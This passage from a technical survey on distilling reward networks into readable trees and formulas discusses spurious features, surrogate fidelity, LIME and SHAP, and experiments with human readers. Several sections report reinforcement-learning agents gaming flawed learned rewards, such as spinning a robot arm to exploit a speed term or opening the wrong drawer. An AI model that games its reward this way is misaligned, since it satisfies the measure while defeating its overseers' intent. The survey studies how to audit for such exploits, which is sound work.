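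In principle the potential needn't be readable, so the engineer could use the value estimates of an agent trained on the network. But shaping can affect what an agent has learned if training stops before it reaches the best policy. People who read only the tree would then miss part of what influenced the agent, the problem that training on the surrogate was meant to solve.

Another option is to build the guidance into the sparse reward itself, as Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues (2021) do in *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. A teacher who knows the original reward and its best policies designs a new reward for a learner. The new reward can be non-zero only at the goal and in a limited number of other states, and any policy that is best under it must also be best under the original. Within these limits, the teacher makes the reward as informative as possible, judging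 it by

h-step gap = reward up to h steps ahead after the best action − the same after a worse action

A short-sighted learner can recognise the best action if the gap is already large for small h. On square 1 of the corridor, the gap in immediate reward is 0.1 under the network and 0 under the tree. The tree's gap stays at 0 until the learner adds up four rewards. Shaping with the best policy's values gives the largest possible score on this measure, but it makes the reward non-zero in most states. Devidze and colleagues instead add one state at a time, choosing whichever improves the score most.

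The experiment used a grid of 49 squares divided into four rooms, with a single reward at the goal, and trained agents 40 times on each version of the reward. Agents learned poor policies from a hand-made reward that gave +1 for the best action and −1 for the others in five chosen states. The optimised reward fixed this with the same five states, and agents did about as well with only three states selected by the algorithm.

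In another task, the agent had to pick up a key near one end of a line before going to a goal at the other end. Agents learned nothing useful from the original reward, which they received only at the goal. They learned much faster when the teacher could add rewards in just 5 of the 40 states of a simplified version of the task. One of the added rewards was for picking up the key.

This method has three limits when applied to a reward network. The teacher needs the best policy in advance, so the engineer would have to solve the task under the network before designing the readable reward. The guarantee covers only the environment used in the design. Readers of the result would know what reward the agent receives, but they might wrongly conclude that the network rewards the key for its own sake.

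*Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2024) describes a later version in which the teacher redesigns the reward as the learner improves, keeping it within a fixed form such as a tree. This adapts the guidance to each stage of training, but an auditor would have to read a series of rewards.

### Agents trained on short formulas

Agents can learn from very short reward formulas, at least when a separate process selects the formulas. In *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, Sheikh, Khadka and colleagues (2020) trained 50 learners on simulated robots. Half were policies that evolved by mutation and selection. The others trained by gradient descent, each with its own formula as the reward. Each formula was a tree of operations three layers deep. The formulas also evolved, and the algorithm kept those whose learners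 earned the highest total score from the environment. All the learners shared their experience.

LISR, which combines the formulas with evolution, beat evolution alone on three of the four robot tasks. Learners using only the formulas did poorly on all four. They did better on games with a few discrete actions, reaching the top score on two out of four, although the paper's text and a figure caption differ on which two.

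Sheikh and colleagues print one formula from the end of training on a helicopter game. It has 22 operations, compared with 5,634 parameters in the neural reward module they used as a baseline. They don't claim that people can interpret it. It is short enough to check by hand, but only by following all 22 operations. If each operation does what its name suggests and the code for the agent's action is never negative, the formula returns 0 in every state. An agent can't learn anything from a constant reward, so any success with this formula would come from selection or luck.

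LISR also differs from distillation in that it keeps formulas that produce good agents, as judged by the true score, rather than formulas that match a network's outputs. LISR's results therefore provide little evidence about whether a formula chosen for fidelity would train a good agent.

In more recent work, language models write readable rewards as code. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) reports that the best candidates beat the original hand-written reward on several tasks, but the average candidate did worse. This approach also selects from many candidate rewards and has no reward network to copy.

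### A new agent on a frozen reward

A surrogate is usually fitted to a finished reward network, so any agent trained on it starts from scratch on a fixed reward. Reward networks often fail when used this way, even without distillation. Usually the network and an agent learn together. People compare clips of the agent's latest behaviour, so when the agent exploits an error in the network, they can correct it in the next comparisons. When a new agent is trained on the final network, nobody corrects the errors it exploits.

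McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, measured the difference on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that has to run. They trained each reward network on 2,000 synthetic comparisons while an agent learned alongside it. They then froze the network, trained new agents on it, and scored them by the true reward. They varied the original agent's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps but kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they trained ten reward networks and five new agents per network.

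Longer training of the original agents improved them, but the new agents did worse. With 8 million steps, the comparisons came mostly from skilled running, whereas with 1 million they covered good and bad behaviour more evenly. McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that the network in the longer runs learned little about how to get from bad behaviour to good, which is what a new agent needs first. On a 10-by-10 grid, longer runs increased the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards, but the new agents did no worse.

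In a larger grid, the agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms. The original agents rarely entered the other room, and the networks sometimes wrongly gave high rewards there. Some new agents did much better than the originals, and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the reward was the average of five networks' outputs, every new agent did at least as well as the original, because averaging tended to shrink the false rewards.

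A small tree might have a similar effect by averaging false rewards with true ones inside a leaf, but it might also spread a false reward over the whole leaf and make it easier for the agent to find. The result would depend partly on the fitting data, which should include the behaviour of agents early in training as well as the states of a trained agent. These experiments are also a reason to compare agents trained on a surrogate with new agents trained on the frozen network. If agents trained on the surrogate do worse than the agent that learned alongside the network, the frozen network may be the cause.

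### Distilled formulas in other parts of training

No published experiment appears to compare agents trained on a tree or formula distilled from a reward network with agents trained on the network itself. *AutoRule* (2025) comes close for language models, but its reward adds the share of readable rules that a response satisfies to the score of an ordinary reward model. The agent can therefore still exploit the reward model, which is not readable.

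Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, ran the same kind of comparison on learned training rules, which are small neural networks that replace part of the algorithm that updates an agent. They used symbolic regression to distill each network without internal memory into a formula, trained agents with the network and with the formula, and compared the returns. They did not try this on the networks with memory, because symbolic regression would have had to handle hundreds of variables.

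For a rule with seven inputs, all calculated from the same two quantities, the formula worked about as well as the network. For a rule with eight inputs, the formula performed poorly, and in one case agents in new environments produced invalid results. For a rule with about 20 inputs, it failed completely because the search settled on nearly constant formulas. Goldie and colleagues also found that the most accurate formula consistently produced better agents than one chosen to balance accuracy and simplicity. They learned each original rule only once, so the exact point of failure is uncertain.

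A nearly constant formula would also be useless if it served as a reward, so the difficulty with many inputs probably applies to rewards too. Small errors may matter less in a reward than in a training rule, because a training rule affects every update, while a reward can be wrong in many places without changing the best policy.

Distilled policies also lose performance on harder tasks, but this may be weaker evidence about how well rewards can be distilled. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), a tree copied from a cart-and-pole policy earned 488 on average, compared with 500 for the original network. On HalfCheetah, a tree earned 5,023 and the network 8,898. The true reward on HalfCheetah is the robot's forward speed minus a penalty for large actions. A short formula can express that reward exactly, even though the tree, with a maximum size of 1,024,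 could not match the network's performance.

### The missing experiment

The missing comparison needs a task with a known true reward. Researchers would train a reward network on preferences generated from that reward, freeze it, and distil it into surrogates of several sizes, such as trees with 5, 20, 100 and 500 leaves and formulas with 5 and 20 operations. They would then train new agents on the network, on each surrogate and on the true reward, using the same algorithm and number of steps. Ten reward networks with five agents per reward would require 350 training runs, plus a few on the true reward.

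The researchers would score each trained policy by its returns under the surrogate, the network and the true reward. To make these scores comparable, they could scale each one so that a random policy gets 0 and the best policy found by any agent in the experiment gets 1. They could then compare the three scores to find the likely cause of a failure.

| Under the surrogate | Under the network | Under the true reward | Likely explanation |
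|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | The agent failed to learn, perhaps because the surrogate is too flat |
| High | Low | Low | The surrogate departs from the network in a harmful way |
| High | High | Low | The surrogate copied a fault in the network |
| High | Low | High | The surrogate left out a fault in the network |

A low score under the surrogate means that the agent trained on it earned less of its reward than some other agent, perhaps one trained on the network. Adding shaping to the surrogate and retraining the agent would test whether the flatness of the surrogate's reward caused the low score.

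Two more groups of agents would make the results easier to interpret. One would train on a neural network distilled from the reward network, to separate the effect of copying it from the effect of simplifying it. The other would train on trees fitted directly to the preferences. Bewley and colleagues have trained useful agents on such trees, so if distilled trees of the same size do no better, the reward network adds nothing.

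The test could need fewer resources if it used recorded data. *PrefMoE* (2026) follows a common procedure in which a learned reward labels a fixed set of transitions and a policy then trains on the labelled data. Replacing the network with a tree changes only the labelling step. But the policy would learn only from recorded transitions, so the test would reveal little about errors that an agent finds by exploring.

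How large a surrogate must be to work matters as much as whether it works at all. If agents trained on a 20-leaf tree earned as much true reward as agents trained on the network, engineers would have good reason to discard the network on that task. If the tree needed 500 leaves, it would still define the agent's training reward exactly, but few people could read it.

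## Whether a simple surrogate hides spurious features

A tree with 20 leaves has to leave out most of what a large reward network has learned. This does no harm if the omitted details are noise, but they may include a spurious feature, something that accompanied reward in the training data without being a reason for it. Auditors are often looking for such features, and a surrogate can omit one and still match the network closely.

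Suppose a network has two inputs, each either 0 or 1. A is a real reason for reward and B is spurious. Each equals 1 half the time, the two agree in 95% of the data, and the network's reward is

0.5A + 0.5B

A tree with a single split on A predicts 0.975 when A is 1 and 0.025 when A is 0. The tree has an R² of 0.95 and doesn't include B. If an agent can't change A but can set B to 1 at any time, it can earn 0.5 per step from the network when A is 0, while someone reading the tree would expect it to earn almost nothing.

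### Four ways a feature can vanish

In this example, the tree uses A in place of B, so adding B would mainly improve its predictions in the 5% of the data where the two differ. The more closely A and B agree, the less fidelity the tree loses by omitting B.

A surrogate can also omit a feature because the feature matters only in rare states, like the high-reward state that reduced an otherwise perfect surrogate's R² by about 2%.

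Pruning removes features that have little effect on the reward in the fitting data, even if they are common and independent of everything else. Suppose a robot arm's reward is 0.02 times its speed minus its distance from a target. If speed and distance vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.2, speed accounts for only 1% of the variation in reward, so pruning could easily remove it. An agent that learns to spin at a speed of 50 gets a reward of 1 per step from speed alone, as much as it would gain by moving five standard deviations closer to the target.

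Finally, a surrogate may hide a spurious feature because its readable inputs never included that feature. A tree whose inputs are object positions can't include the score display that the Seaquest network relied on. Michaud and colleagues describe an imaginary driving agent that learns to reward braking when the dashboard brake light is on, because the light comes on whenever a human driver brakes. If the surrogate's inputs include the brake pedal but not the light, the pedal gives it exactly the same information, so there is no unexplained error for an auditor to notice.

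An input can also be present in a form that the surrogate can't use. Eshbaugh trained a network on noisy values of x sin(x) for x between −4 and 4. The function has the same value at x and −x, so the best straight line through it is flat. The network fitted the data with an R² of 0.98, but the linear surrogate's R² with the network was −0.01. Someone who read only the line would conclude that x has no effect, although the network has no other input. The poor fit reveals the problem here, but the overall fit might still look good if the reward had ten other inputs whose effects a linear model captured well.

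### Equally good surrogates

A tree that splits on B also has an R² of 0.95. Small differences in the sample determine which feature the fitting algorithm picks. If the two fits tie, the choice may depend on the order of the columns in the data. An auditor who gets the tree with B will object to the network at once, while an auditor who gets the tree with A will probably approve the same network.

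Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, note that a black-box model can have several high-fidelity explanations that look quite different, which is the Rashomon effect that Vidal and Ferry describe. They also found that high-fidelity explanations can omit features people object to and raise people's trust in the model.

When several models fit data about the world equally well, there may be no way to tell which is right. In distillation, the auditor can find out by querying the network. Comparing fits on the original data is a poor substitute. A one-split tree reaches an R² of 0.95 without feature A and also without feature B, so either feature looks unnecessary, even though the network uses both.

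The tie exists only because the surrogate is so small. A tree with four leaves would split on both features and match the network exactly, and an ordinary linear model would recover both weights.

### Spurious features in learned rewards

The example would matter little if reward networks rarely learned features like B. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) looked for such features in three simulated robot tasks: moving the tip of an arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They took a policy trained on the true reward and replaced between none and all of its actions with random ones, which produced 324 trajectories of varying quality. They used the true reward to label every pair of trajectories, giving 52,326 preferences. They then trained a reward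 network on these preferences and new agents on the network's reward.

| Task | Test preferences predicted correctly | Success rate, trained on network | Success rate, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Poor training doesn't explain the failures, because on every task the agents trained on the network's reward got a higher return under that reward than the agents trained on the true reward did. In Reacher, the returns were 45.0 and 3.4.

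The Reacher agents folded the arm and spun it. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the force applied. In the training data, however, speed was slightly correlated with reward, so the network learned a small positive weight for speed. Spinning took the speed far outside its usual range, so even this small weight produced a large reward. Agents did much better when Tien and colleagues removed speed and the other irrelevant inputs from the network. A heavily pruned tree fitted to the training data would probably have left out speed, so it would not have shown why the agents spun the arm.

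In the feeding task, the fault involved a relevant input. The network rewarded a low signed difference between the spoon and the mouth when it should have rewarded a small distance. The signed difference kept falling as the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the person's head. Most training trajectories approached from the front, where the two rules agree. An auditor who checked only the feature names would have found nothing wrong, and removing the irrelevant inputs didn't fix the problem.

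All these preferences were synthetic. The failure also isn't universal. On the running task HalfCheetah, networks trained on 7,140 or more preferences roughly matched the true reward when comparing the two kinds of agent. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of dependence on spurious correlations "reward confusion".

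*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) reports the same fault in reward networks for a simulated robot that had to pick up the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in training. A network that didn't use images predicted 98.0% of new preferences correctly, but only 54.0% after the researchers swapped the colours. For a network that used images, accuracy fell from 83.3% to 16.7%, so it usually favoured the smaller, red cube. But when the task was to push the larger cube, the network without images still scored 98.7% after the swap.

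No surrogate fitted only to these training trajectories could reliably expose the fault, because size and colour always went together in them. On that data, a tree that splits on size gives exactly the same outputs as one that splits on colour. The preference labels didn't distinguish the two features either. Accuracy on the swapped images rose to 70.7% when Hwang and colleagues added a second task with the opposite colours and gave the network the reason for each preference, which was the cube's size.

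A high average score can also hide a spurious feature when the correlation is weaker. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied Robometer, a reward model that scores video of a robot against an instruction, here to open the middle drawer. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but this fell to 54%, barely better than guessing, when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. The average was high because most failures were of other kinds, which Robometer detected well.

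Training against Robometer raised the robot's success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's measure of success raised the success rate by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6 points. On a real robot, agents trained against Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 8.3% before training. A surrogate's average fidelity could hide the same weakness.

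### What a missing feature can reveal

Simplification can also make a wrong reward easier to recognise. An auditor who knows the task can list what should matter and compare a small tree with the list in a minute or two. Kalra and Brown's cart-and-pole tree had no boundary at the edge of the track, which pointed to the fault. In the feeding task, the auditor would expect the tree to lower the reward on both sides of the mouth. If it did so on only one side, the auditor would ask what happens behind the head. Such gaps would be harder to notice in a surrogate that included every weak effect in the network.

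However, Kalra and Brown's tree was itself the reward, so a boundary missing from the tree was also missing from the reward. When a tree is distilled from a network, the network may still contain a boundary that the tree lacks, so the auditor has to query the network with the cart out of bounds.

The same quick test would work for a spurious feature, but the auditor has no reason to run it. An auditor doesn't expect a robot arm's reward to depend on how fast the arm spins, so a tree that omits speed is no surprise. Reading a small surrogate is therefore a much better way to find missing reasons than spurious ones.

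### When absence is evidence

Sometimes a surrogate omits a feature because the original model doesn't use it. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, tested this on risk scores, not rewards. The Chicago police had released 16 features of people they had scored for risk of being involved in a shooting, and said that the score used only 8 of them. Tan and colleagues fitted an additive surrogate with a separate curve for each of the 16. It gave weight to the 8 that the police had named and none to the others. The other 8 did help to predict actual shootings, so the surrogate didn't omit them for being uninformative.

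They also tried a simple published formula for the risk that someone stopped by the New York police was carrying a weapon. The formula has three terms, and the data had 40 features. The surrogate recovered all three weights and gave the other features zero weight.

Both surrogates had room for every feature. When a surrogate has to leave features out, its error limits how large an effect it can hide. Suppose an omitted feature B adds d to the network's reward whenever it is present, whatever the other inputs are. Let u be the average variance that remains in B once the features in the surrogate are known. Then

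mean squared error ≥ d² × u

and therefore

d ≤ √(mean squared error / u)

For the tree that splits on A, u is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 and d is 0.5, so the error must be at least 0.0119, which is the tree's actual error. The table shows how large an effect could remain hidden if a surrogate's mean squared error were only 0.0001, which corresponds to an R² of 0.9996 when rewards vary as much as in the example.

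| Omitted feature | u | Largest hidden effect |
|---|---|---|
| Present half the time, independent of the rest | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Agrees with an included feature 95% of the time | 0.0475 | 0.05 |
| Agrees with an included feature 99.9% of the time | 0.001 | 0.32 |
| Present in 1 state in 10,000, independent of the rest | 0.0001 | 1.0 |
| Always agrees with an included feature | 0 | no limit |

A close fit is therefore strong evidence that a common, independent feature has no large effect. It is weak evidence about a feature that is rare or closely correlated with another, and no evidence about a feature that always occurs with another.

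The limit applies only to the distribution on which the auditor measured the error, and only if the feature always has the same effect. In Reacher, speed had a larger effect at higher speeds, so an auditor would have learned little about spinning from a limit calculated from ordinary arm movements.

### Checks for omitted features

The most direct check is to query the network on inputs that separate correlated features. If changing an input affects the network but not the surrogate, the surrogate has omitted that input. Setting B to 1 while A stays at 0 raises the network's reward from 0 to 0.5 but leaves the tree's prediction at 0.025. The auditor doesn't have to suspect B in advance, because a program can run Chlenski and colleagues' attribution test on every input. With 50 inputs and 10,000 recorded states, this takes about half a million queries.

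The changes to the inputs have to be large enough to cover what an agent could do. A small change in speed would have had almost no effect on the Reacher network's output. To find the cause of the spinning, Tien and colleagues looked at how strongly the reward responded to each input and how far that input ranged when the trained agent acted. Strange outputs for impossible states may not matter. Changing one input at a time can also miss effects that appear only when two inputs change together.

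For images, the auditor has to alter the scene, not just a number. Luo and colleagues re-rendered each robot recording, returning every object that the instruction didn't name to its original position. They used Robometer's score for the altered recording as the reward, so opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. Training on these scores raised the success rate by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points.

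For text, the auditor can change a response's length or style but keep its content. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) argues that a robust reward should not respond to such changes. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) considers the complementary case, in which the training data includes altered answers that differ from the originals in one quality that should affect the reward.

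These queries may turn up many omitted features, not all of which will affect an agent. Luo and colleagues argue that training makes an outcome more common if its average reward is higher than that of the outcomes it can replace. In a task where the robot had to stack a particular cube, they used recordings made before training to predict which of three cube arrangements would lead to more wrong stacks. Training raised the share of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in the predicted arrangement and did not raise it in the other two. In the example with A and B, an agent that cannot change A from 0 can raise its reward from 0 to 0.5 by switching B on, so B is worth checking.

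Another check is to model the residual, which is the network's reward minus the surrogate's. In the example, the residual is ±0.475 when A and B differ and ±0.025 when they agree, so sorting the states by the size of the residual puts every state where they differ at the top. A second tree fitted to the residuals would split on B first, because the original tree has already captured everything a single split on A can explain. This check needs no new inputs, but it finds nothing if the sample has no states where A and B differ.

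Refitting the tree to fresh samples can reveal a tie between two correlated features, A and B. If each of ten trees is equally likely to split on A or B, the chance that all ten split on A is about one in a thousand. But if the network's reward were 0.6A + 0.4B, a split on A would have an R² of 0.97 and a split on B would have 0.93. With large samples, every tree would split on A, and the auditor might wrongly conclude from their agreement that B doesn't matter.

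Refitting on data in which the features are no longer correlated is more informative. If the auditor makes all four combinations of A and B equally common, the original tree's R² falls from 0.95 to about 0.1. The best one-split tree reaches only 0.5, so a good fit requires both features.

A similar idea can improve the reward network's own training data. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses a variance-based test to find features whose importance the demonstrations leave unclear, then requests demonstrations that target them. It also uses a language model to screen out features that seem irrelevant to the task. An auditor looking for spurious features would have to skip this screening, because it is designed to remove them.

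None of these refits can reveal a feature that is missing from the surrogate's inputs, so the auditor should also add inputs. Tan and colleagues deliberately include features such as race and gender even if the original model may not have used them. Leaving them out would spread any bias across the features that correlate with them and make it harder to see. For a reward network, the extra inputs might include the score display, the background colour and the length of a response. The tree can stay small, because the extra inputs only give the fitting algorithm more features to choose from.

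A large, persistent error suggests that the surrogate's inputs lack a feature the original model uses. For COMPAS, none of the models that Tan and colleagues tried, including a random forest, had a typical error much below 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Adding about 3,000 people to the training data lowered the error only from 2.00 to 1.98, so they suspected missing features more than a shortage of data. This reasoning is stronger for a reward network, which can label any number of transitions without noise. If a large, flexible model still fits badly after millions of examples, its inputs are probably incomplete. A small error doesn't show that the inputs are complete, since leaving out the brake light would cause no error at all.

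Tan and colleagues also propose a statistical test for missing features. They train one model to predict the risk score and another to predict the real outcome, then check whether the two tend to make large errors on the same people. The correlation between the errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores they studied. But the test can detect a missing feature only if the feature helps predict both the score and the real outcome. On a reward network, it could reveal a missing reason for reward but would miss a spurious feature that doesn't help predict the true reward.

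## Local and global explanations, and what people learn from them

A small global surrogate leaves features out because it has to describe the whole reward network. An auditor who wants to know why one state scored highly can instead fit a separate surrogate to the network's outputs near that state. This local surrogate only has to match the network there, so it can be very short and still include a feature that a global one would drop.

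In one example, a delivery robot's speed lies between 0 and 1. The network's reward equals the speed when nobody is near and minus the speed when a person is near, so the best policy is to drive fast through empty corridors and stop near people.

### Fitting a linear model around one state

LIME, the method behind Russell and Santos's local rankings, explains one state in four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the state by changing its inputs at random.
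2. Run the network on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original state.
4. Fit a linear model that uses only a few inputs, by minimising

sum of weight × (network's reward − linear model's reward)² + penalty for each input used

Suppose the robot moves at speed 0.8 with nobody near. Copies of this situation with speeds of 0.7 and 0.9 get rewards of 0.7 and 0.9, so the local model is reward = speed. When the robot is beside a person, the same procedure gives reward = −speed. Both models are exactly right where they apply.

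The result depends on the size of the neighbourhood. If half the copies add a person to the scene, and each of these counts half as much as a copy without one, the weight on speed falls from 1 to 0.33. If all copies count equally, it falls to 0. Many networks are piecewise linear, so in a very narrow neighbourhood a linear model fits almost perfectly, but it may be wrong about the larger changes an agent can make.

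### Dividing one reward among its inputs

SHAP takes the gap between one state's reward and the average reward, and divides it among the inputs. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among the players. Imagine revealing the inputs one at a time. Then

share of an input = average, over all orders, of the change in expected reward when that input is revealed

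For the robot at speed 0.8 with nobody near, with all speeds equally common and a person near half the time, the expected rewards are:

| Inputs revealed | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Speed | 0 |
| Nobody near | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.8 |

Speed adds nothing if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.15. The absence of people adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second, so its share is 0.65. The two shares add up to 0.8.

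LIME gave speed a weight of 1, and SHAP gives it a share of 0.15. The numbers differ because LIME estimates how the reward would change if the speed changed, while SHAP estimates how much this particular speed raised the reward above average. At a speed of 0.5, the SHAP share is 0, but changing the speed would still change the reward by the same amount.

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) applied SHAP to policies that play video games. One policy took the same action throughout its recorded games of Ms. Pac-Man, so there was no variation to divide among the features, and every feature's share was close to zero. The shares would also be close to zero for a reward network that gave the same high reward in every recorded state, even if it did so for an odd reason.

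SHAP also needs the network's output when some inputs are unknown, but a network can't run on a partial input. An easy solution is to fill in the unknown inputs with values from other states. Qian and colleagues warn that hiding inputs carelessly can produce states unlike any in the data and make the shares unreliable. They instead average over states that the policy visits and that match the known inputs.

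That avoids strange states, but it can credit an input that the network ignores. Suppose a network's reward is A, and another feature B agrees with A 95% of the time. In a state where both equal 1, knowing B alone raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.95, because B predicts A. B's share is then 0.225 and A's is 0.275, so an auditor would suspect that the network relies on B. Filling the gaps independently gives B a share of 0, but it requires querying the network on states where A and B differ, which may be rare or impossible.

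### One average for two regimes

An auditor who wants a single account of the robot's reward might fit a linear model to all the states. If a person is near half the time, the best one is

reward = 0.5 if nobody is near, −0.5 if somebody is

Speed has a weight of zero because its good effect in one situation cancels its bad effect in the other. The model has an R² of 0.75, which many people would accept. Someone who reads it will expect the trained agent to avoid people and have no preference about speed. Every local explanation is correct and contradicts this expectation.

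*Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a review of models that adapt to their context, calls this a phantom population, an average case that matches none of the real groups. It also describes fits in which the largest group dominates. If the corridor is empty 90% of the time, the best linear model gives speed a weight of 0.8 everywhere.

| How often nobody is near | Overall R² | R² with nobody near | R² with a person near |
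|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.83 | 0.96 | −2.24 |

The second model fits better overall but is more dangerous to believe, because it gets the direction wrong in the situation where speed can hurt someone.

The problem is more the linear form than the attempt to describe the whole reward at once. A tree with four leaves, split first on whether a person is near and then on speed, has an R² of 0.94 and shows both directions of speed's effect. But this robot's reward has only two regimes. A reward with fifty would need a much larger tree, and pruning that tree would again merge some of the regimes.

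Averaging the local explanations doesn't fully solve the problem either. The average size of SHAP's shares is 0.125 for speed and 0.5 for the presence of people. These averages include speed but don't show the direction of its effect. Russell and Santos's check, which compares local and global importance, would raise a warning because LIME ranks speed first and the global linear model gives it no weight.

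### Reporting where a fit is unreliable

For a local explanation, Yao and colleagues recommend stating how the neighbourhood was chosen, how the copies were made, and how much the result varies with the random seed. They also ask for a local R², the ordinary R² with each copy counted by its weight. This R² tends to be lowest where two regimes meet. If the robot's reward changes sign when a person comes within 2 metres, a linear model centred on 2 metres has to fit a jump, and its coefficient for distance depends mostly on the width of the neighbourhood.

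For a set of local explanations, they suggest reporting coverage, the share of test cases with an acceptable local fit. For a global surrogate, they suggest listing where it disagrees with the local explanations and marking those regions as unreliable. The robot's list would contain every state if people are near half the time, but only the 10% of states with a person near if the corridor is usually empty. The second list is more useful because readers can use it to see where an otherwise good surrogate is unreliable.

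### Rewards that add up over time

LIME and SHAP were designed for models that make a separate prediction for each input, but a series of rewards that each look sensible can together encourage behavior nobody wants.

Suppose a warehouse robot earns 1 for picking up a box, −0.2 for putting it down, and 5 for delivering it, which ends the run. With γ = 0.99, picking up the same box and putting it down forever is worth about 40, far more than a delivery. A local explanation of each step would satisfy most auditors, but it would not show this loop because it covers only one step.

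Wehner and colleagues also raise this objection to explanations that alter one state, and add that no sequence of actions may lead to the altered state. They therefore explain a reward with pairs of short trajectories that start in the same state. In their example, a car earns 4 when it drives straight and 2 when it swerves. A person can guess from this pair that the reward penalises swerving. But the pair also fits other explanations, such as a penalty for coming close to the next lane, so people need to see several pairs.

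### Counterfactual trajectories

In each pair, one trajectory comes from an agent trained on the learned reward, and the other, the counterfactual, shows what the agent might have done instead. Wehner and colleagues score candidate pairs on six criteria taken from research on explanation:

| Criterion | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference in average reward between the two trajectories |
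| Proximity | Similar positions, actions and surroundings |
| Diversity | Lengths, starting times and directions of change unlike those of earlier pairs |
| State importance | A starting state in which the policy strongly favours some actions |
| Realisticness | A higher reward for the counterfactual, as a trained agent would be likelier to produce it |
| Sparsity | Short trajectories |

A weighted sum combines the six into one number. The main search method treats every state in the agent's run as a possible starting point. It builds up alternative actions step by step from each one, plays random continuations to estimate how good a pair each action could lead to, and keeps the best pair. A faster method deviates from the agent's actions three times and then lets the policy continue. The main method took about 15 seconds per pair and the faster one about 5. The main method's pairs scored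 1.44, compared with 1.32 for the faster method's pairs and 1.10 for random pairs.

The test environment was a small grid representing a burning building. The true reward was 10 for each person rescued and 1 for each step spent using a fire extinguisher. Wehner and colleagues trained a reward network on 1,000 expert runs and generated pairs of trajectories to explain it. They then trained a second neural network, standing in for a human reader, on 800 pairs to predict the learned reward. Its input for each trajectory was 46 hand-made features, such as the number of people saved.

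On new pairs, the stand-in's predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the learned reward, so they accounted for at most about 36% of its variation. The stand-in learned most from pairs produced by the main search method and much less from random pairs. Wehner and colleagues suggest that the stand-in had too few examples, the features lost information, or the pairs covered too few situations. They also found that the learned reward was noisy, with different values for apparently similar situations.

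The stand-in learned most when validity had a high weight. Giving sparsity more weight made little difference or slightly reduced learning, but Wehner and colleagues caution against applying this result to people, who can compare only a few things at once. A person is also unlikely to study 800 pairs. The experiment covers one reward in one environment, and no human reader took part.

The pairs of trajectories don't fully answer the objection that motivated them. Those from the main method averaged 2.76 steps, in runs of 75 steps, so they still wouldn't show a plan whose reward comes after 30 steps. The two trajectories in a pair can also end in different states. In that case potential shaping doesn't cancel, and a reader could mistake the resulting difference in reward for a real preference.

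There is some evidence that people benefit from counterfactuals in general. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of people working with computer agents, reports benefits from counterfactual explanations and shortcomings in confidence scores, but it compared explanations of an agent's decisions, not of its reward.

### What people learn about a reward

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) proposes four tests of whether people understand a robot's reward function. People describe in their own words how the robot decides, pick the relevant features from a list and weigh them, choose the best of several trajectories, and demonstrate what they think is the best behaviour.

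The first two tests compare the person's answer with the truth:

score = items in both answers / items in either answer

The items are the features and their order of importance. If a robot's reward depends on distance and speed, with distance mattering more, there are three items. Someone who gets all three right but adds colour as the least important feature has six items and scores 3/6. These two tests therefore give lower scores to people who believe in a spurious feature. The score for a demonstration is its reward divided by the best possible reward, so a person with a wrong idea of the features can still get full marks if that idea leads to the same behaviour.

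Sanneman and Shah expected feature-based explanations to work better for simple tasks and examples of behaviour to work better for complex ones. A year later, *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) reported the results of their experiments with people. Rewards with more features were harder to understand and took more mental effort. Showing people the reward directly worked well at every level of complexity, although full or nearly full information was associated with a higher workload. Abstractions, which combine several features into one broader concept, worked next best. They reduced the workload, and people liked them better when the reward was complex.

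These results favour short, readable rewards and count against the expectation that examples of behaviour would work better on complex tasks. But the rewards were linear, and the direct explanation was the reward itself. A surrogate for a reward network may be inaccurate, and the experiments don't test whether a clear but slightly inaccurate explanation helps or misleads people.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested how well 124 people understood an agent that played a simple strategy game, in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. One group saw no explanation. The others saw saliency maps, bars showing how much of each type of reward the agent predicted, or both. The participants predicted the agent's actions and described how it made decisions. Only the group with both explanations understood the agent significantly better than the group with none. The bars divide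 the agent's forecast of future reward by type, so they address the problem of rewards that add up over time. However, they explain only one agent's forecasts, not the reward function behind them.

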